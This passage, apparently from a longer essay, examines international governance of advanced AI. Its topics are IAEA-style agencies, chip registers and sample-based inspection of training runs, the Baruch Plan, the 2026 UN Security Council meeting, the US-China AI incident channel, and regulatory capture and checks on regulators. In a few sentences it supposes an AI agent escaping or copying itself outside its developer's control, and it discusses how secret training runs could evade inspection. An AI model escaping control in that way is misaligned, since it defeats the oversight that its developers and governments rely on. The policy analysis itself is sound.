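In May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that superintelligence would probably require an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They proposed that any project above a certain level of ability or computing power should have to accept inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment.

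The IAEA, founded in 1957, mainly keeps track of nuclear material. Countries declare what they have, and inspectors count it, seal it, watch it with cameras and compare it with the records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so its inspectors try to detect a loss of that size in time for other countries to react. It cannot punish anyone. If its board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

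The International Atomic Energy Agency's record is mixed. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but North Korea expelled them ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them now.

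The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an agency should certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and certified countries would refuse to buy AI products from the rest. Aviation already works in a similar way. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Mexico's regulator did not meet international safety standards, and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the FAA lifted the restriction in September 2023.

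Countries can shut offenders out of their markets without permission from the UN Security Council. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The EU, with about 450 million consumers, could do this alone. But the threat works only against developers that want to sell something, so it would not stop a government from training a model for its own army.

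Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in 2023, proposing that a single international laboratory be the only one legally allowed to build the most advanced AI. This would end the race between companies, but whoever controlled the laboratory would have no competitor.

### Counting and inspecting chips

All these plans depend on knowing who is training which AI systems. Compute is the easiest input to monitor, because chips are physical objects and few factories make the best ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. An agency could record each chip at the factory and require the chip's owners to report every sale, as in MIRI's draft treaty.

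Large sites are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and is visible in satellite images during construction. A cluster of 16 chips, the draft treaty's threshold, is easier to hide because it draws only about as much power as ten electric kettles.

Clusters between these extremes are the main difficulty. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and newer H200 chips in violation of American controls. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six days. A register of chips would therefore have to be nearly complete.

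An institution could check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server. A signal in glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a request and its reply take no more than 5 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. This would show that a chip had been moved from Malaysia to Beijing, but not what it was doing.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a way to check that in 2023:

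1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model, a short code that software calculates from the model's numbers. Nobody can reconstruct the model from it.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. They repeat small parts of the recorded training and check that the results match. A fingerprint that matches nothing in the record is evidence of a secret run.

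Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips secretly uses 1,000 of them. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not having been used secretly, so the chance that a sample of 300 includes none of the secretly used chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By examining 0.3% of the chips, inspectors would catch the company about 95% of the time. The secret run would need about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, so monthly inspections might come too late to prevent it, but they would still expose it if the chips kept their fingerprints.

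Chips already in use were not built to support inspection, and an owner with physical access might tamper with them. Modern training also looks increasingly like ordinary use, because much of it consists of a model generating answers that software scores. A thief who copies a finished model doesn't need a training run. Inspection could probably enforce a limit on very large training runs but would be much less effective against small ones.

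Governments would also worry that inspectors were spies, but rivals can accept very intrusive checks when both want the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in a 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. American inspectors lived for years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, where they could X-ray containers leaving the plant.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

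In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman argues that atomic bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, while weaponised AI is likely to be cheap and easy to hide. This is true of copying and running a model, but less true of training a frontier model, which requires enormous sums of money and buildings that satellites can photograph.

A bigger difference is that physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. An AI agency would therefore have to revise its limits constantly, and governments and companies could bargain over each revision.

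Nuclear inspectors also have a narrower job. They look for cheating, since plutonium doesn't move on its own. An AI company could follow every rule, declare every chip and still lose control of a model. To prevent that, inspectors would have to judge whether the model was safe, which nobody can yet do reliably. An IAEA for AI is therefore much closer to being practical for tracking chips than for judging the safety of models.

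Private ownership also makes enforcement harder, because international organisations deal with governments, but companies own most frontier AI. Chesterman notes that bodies like the UN often strongly oppose direct participation by private firms. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, only encouraged companies to obey applicable laws. Later that year, UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact that did not mention an AI agency.

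### The Baruch Plan and the international air force

Governments have twice considered placing a frightening new technology under international control. Chesterman recounts both attempts, drawing on historian Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2023).

Between the world wars, British and American campaigners wanted an international air force to keep the peace. The Economist called the case for internationalising aviation "overwhelming", but many of the plans amounted to the air force of the author's own country under an international flag. In 1944 the great powers settled for a promise that countries would negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" to lend forces to the future Security Council, but no country has concluded one.

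In March 1946 a group of American advisers on atomic energy, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would fail, because a country could run a lawful reactor and secretly divert its fuel. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the most dangerous plants. Any country that ran such a plant itself would then be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess its motives. A flat limit on AI training runs has the same advantage over a ban on training for bad purposes.

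The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. During the talks, the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

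Stalin wanted his own bomb and might have rejected any plan, but the order of the steps gave him a good excuse. The Soviet Union had to open its territory and stop its research while the United States kept its weapons. China could make the same complaint about an AI agreement that began with inspections and left American companies in the lead. Matched steps would be easier to accept. For example, both countries could declare their largest data centres on the same day and then admit inspectors to the same number of sites.

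The missile treaty of 1987 succeeded when the United States and the Soviet Union both already had large arsenals. If rough equality makes agreement easier, the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months is encouraging compared with 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But waiting for full equality would also bring both the United States and China closer to the AI systems they should worry about.

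António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, sees this history more optimistically. In a speech to the Security Council in September 2025, he cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as proof that countries can agree on rules and build institutions for dangerous technologies. He has a point, but the institutions that lasted were far more modest than those Baruch and the air-force campaigners wanted.

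### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On September 23, 2026, the Security Council met at France's initiative to discuss AI. It heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He and Amodei asked countries to set safeguards and to make sure no single company or country controlled the technology.

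BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman, whose main request was political, as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that rivals should cooperate as they had over earlier technologies. Amodei made more specific requests, asking countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing for misuse and loss of control.

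A 1972 treaty bans countries from developing biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Amodei's proposed ban would therefore add little without the verification he also requests. The ban is probably the easiest of his requests to win, though, because no government wants terrorists to have such weapons. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to outlaw helping terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it could extend that requirement to AI.

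Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that his country would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China, cannot pass laws. But after the 2008 financial crisis it backed common rules on how much capital banks must hold, and members wrote them into their own laws, though often late and with changes. Standards for testing AI could spread in the same way.

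The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against rival technology blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models. Promoting them would weaken American companies' hold on AI but also make inspection harder, because anyone can download and run such models.

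An American veto can block any binding resolution in the UN Security Council, so the council cannot at present create an agency or punish a country that ignores one. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* adds that the UN designed many of its procedures "in an era of telegrams". Slowness seems a smaller problem than the veto, since the council can act within days when its permanent members agree.

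Other countries could start without them. According to Aguirre, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared two days before the meeting that people must keep control of AI. They could turn that declaration into shared conditions for selling AI in their markets.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

That same week, after a three-day summit in Washington, Trump and Xi announced a more limited agreement: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Their governments had decided in May to begin new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

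The United States and China did not quite agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese statement, which refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

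More seriously, neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

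The convention that countries adopted in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl, is a useful model. It requires a government to report a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross a border and affect safety in another country, and it lists the facts the report must include. A similar rule for AI could cover any system that enters foreign computers without permission or copies itself outside its developer's control. But the Soviet Union admitted to Chernobyl only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation, and nobody has an equivalent instrument for detecting an AI agent that has escaped in another country.

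A channel also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the two governments to talk regularly before an emergency occurs.

The US and China made some progress in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected their dialogue to include sharing methods for testing models. Sharing these methods could matter more than the communication channel, because inspectors from the two countries need common tests to check a common limit.

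Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the wider gathering that he opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's account of their meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed a human must be involved in launching any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond a similar 2024 understanding that covered only nuclear weapons. But it leaves "major" undefined, and neither country has agreed to let the other check its compliance.

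The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The controls limit China's computing power for now. Bessent also said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it may still buy, because it is building its own industry. A register at TSMC would not cover the chips China makes itself, so the controls may make a later agreement harder to verify.

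The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. So far they have agreed to warn each other after something goes wrong, which gives neither of them evidence about what the other is training.

### When an industry controls its regulator

A national regulator with full authority could still fail if it came to serve the companies it supervised. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result, and that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, mostly to keep out competitors.

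His explanation depends on who has a reason to pay attention. Suppose a rule brings five companies $1 billion in extra profit and costs 100 million customers $20 each. The customers lose twice as much as the companies gain, but few people would study a regulation to save $20, while each company could spend almost $200 million on lobbying and come out ahead. A licence for frontier AI that only the largest developers could afford would fit this pattern, and those developers already spend heavily on politics.

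Companies can also capture a regulator by knowing more than it does. In aviation, an example that supporters of licensing often cite, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its checking. When the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, an office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees working on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

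The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and the FAA let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had too much influence over the FAA, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. Boeing employees had also deceived the FAA about the software, so the company's influence was only part of the problem, though a regulator with more engineers of its own would have been harder to deceive.

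An AI regulator would start in a weaker position, because the companies understand their models better than anyone else and the models keep changing. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each company would help only if someone else paid them, the company could not remove them, and they had the right to publish. METR, for example, had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic. Congress could fund the regulator through a fixed charge on all developers and bar its staff from joining a developer for two years after they leave, although the ban would deter some of the experts it needs.

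### When the regulator itself is dangerous

A regulator that resisted the companies could itself become a threat. It could stop a company because the owner had annoyed the president, or pass the company's secrets to a favoured rival. If it also seized dangerous models, it would possess the systems it was supposed to prevent anyone from having.

The United States once gave a single agency this kind of control. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's nuclear material, built its bombs and decided who could see atomic secrets. Oppenheimer, who had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, lost his security clearance in 1954 after hearings that the government disowned in 2022. The commission later promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety. In 1974 Congress decided that one agency should not do both and split the jobs between separate agencies.

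Courts, open records and expiry dates are the usual protections, and American phone surveillance was a test of all three. A 2001 law let the government demand business records in terrorism investigations. Intelligence agencies used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A secret court, which heard only the government's side, approved the collection more than 30 times. The law had an expiry date, but Congress kept extending it while the public knew nothing about the programme.

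In June 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. An ordinary appeals court then heard both sides and ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme. The law expired a few weeks later, and Congress banned bulk collection before restoring the rest. Judicial review and an expiry date had achieved little for years, but both worked once the records were public.

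An AI regulator would have to keep some secrets, such as how to bypass a model's safeguards. It could still publish every order, the reasons for it and a list of its meetings with companies. It could also act before a court ruled, since a hearing might take longer than a training run. For example, a law could let the regulator halt a run for 14 days and then require it to persuade a judge that the halt was justified, with the company's experts present.

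Dividing authority helps in a different way, and the right division depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous training run and a 10% chance of stopping a safe one. A second body with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent, changes the odds like this:

| Who can stop a run | Chance of missing a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
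|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two bodies | 1% | 19% |
| Only both together | 19% | 1% |

Either body should be able to stop a run on its own if a wrongly stopped run can resume a few weeks later, while a dangerous one might do permanent harm. The regulator's most dangerous powers should require both bodies to agree. Nobody should be able to run a seized model, for example, with the approval of only one.

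The calculation fails if the two bodies make the same mistakes, as they might if both relied on the company's own tests or on the same AI model. Regulators in different countries are less likely to make the same mistakes. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and the EU followed a day later. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, waited until March 13.

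Congress could put an expiry date on the agency's emergency powers and none on the limit on training. Officials would then have to account regularly for how they had used those powers, and the limit would not lapse if Congress failed to agree.

None of this would restrain a government willing to ignore its own courts and legislature. Foreign inspectors might restrain it, at least a little. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have no reason to keep quiet about a president who was misusing it, and an American inspector in China would be equally free to speak about misuse there.
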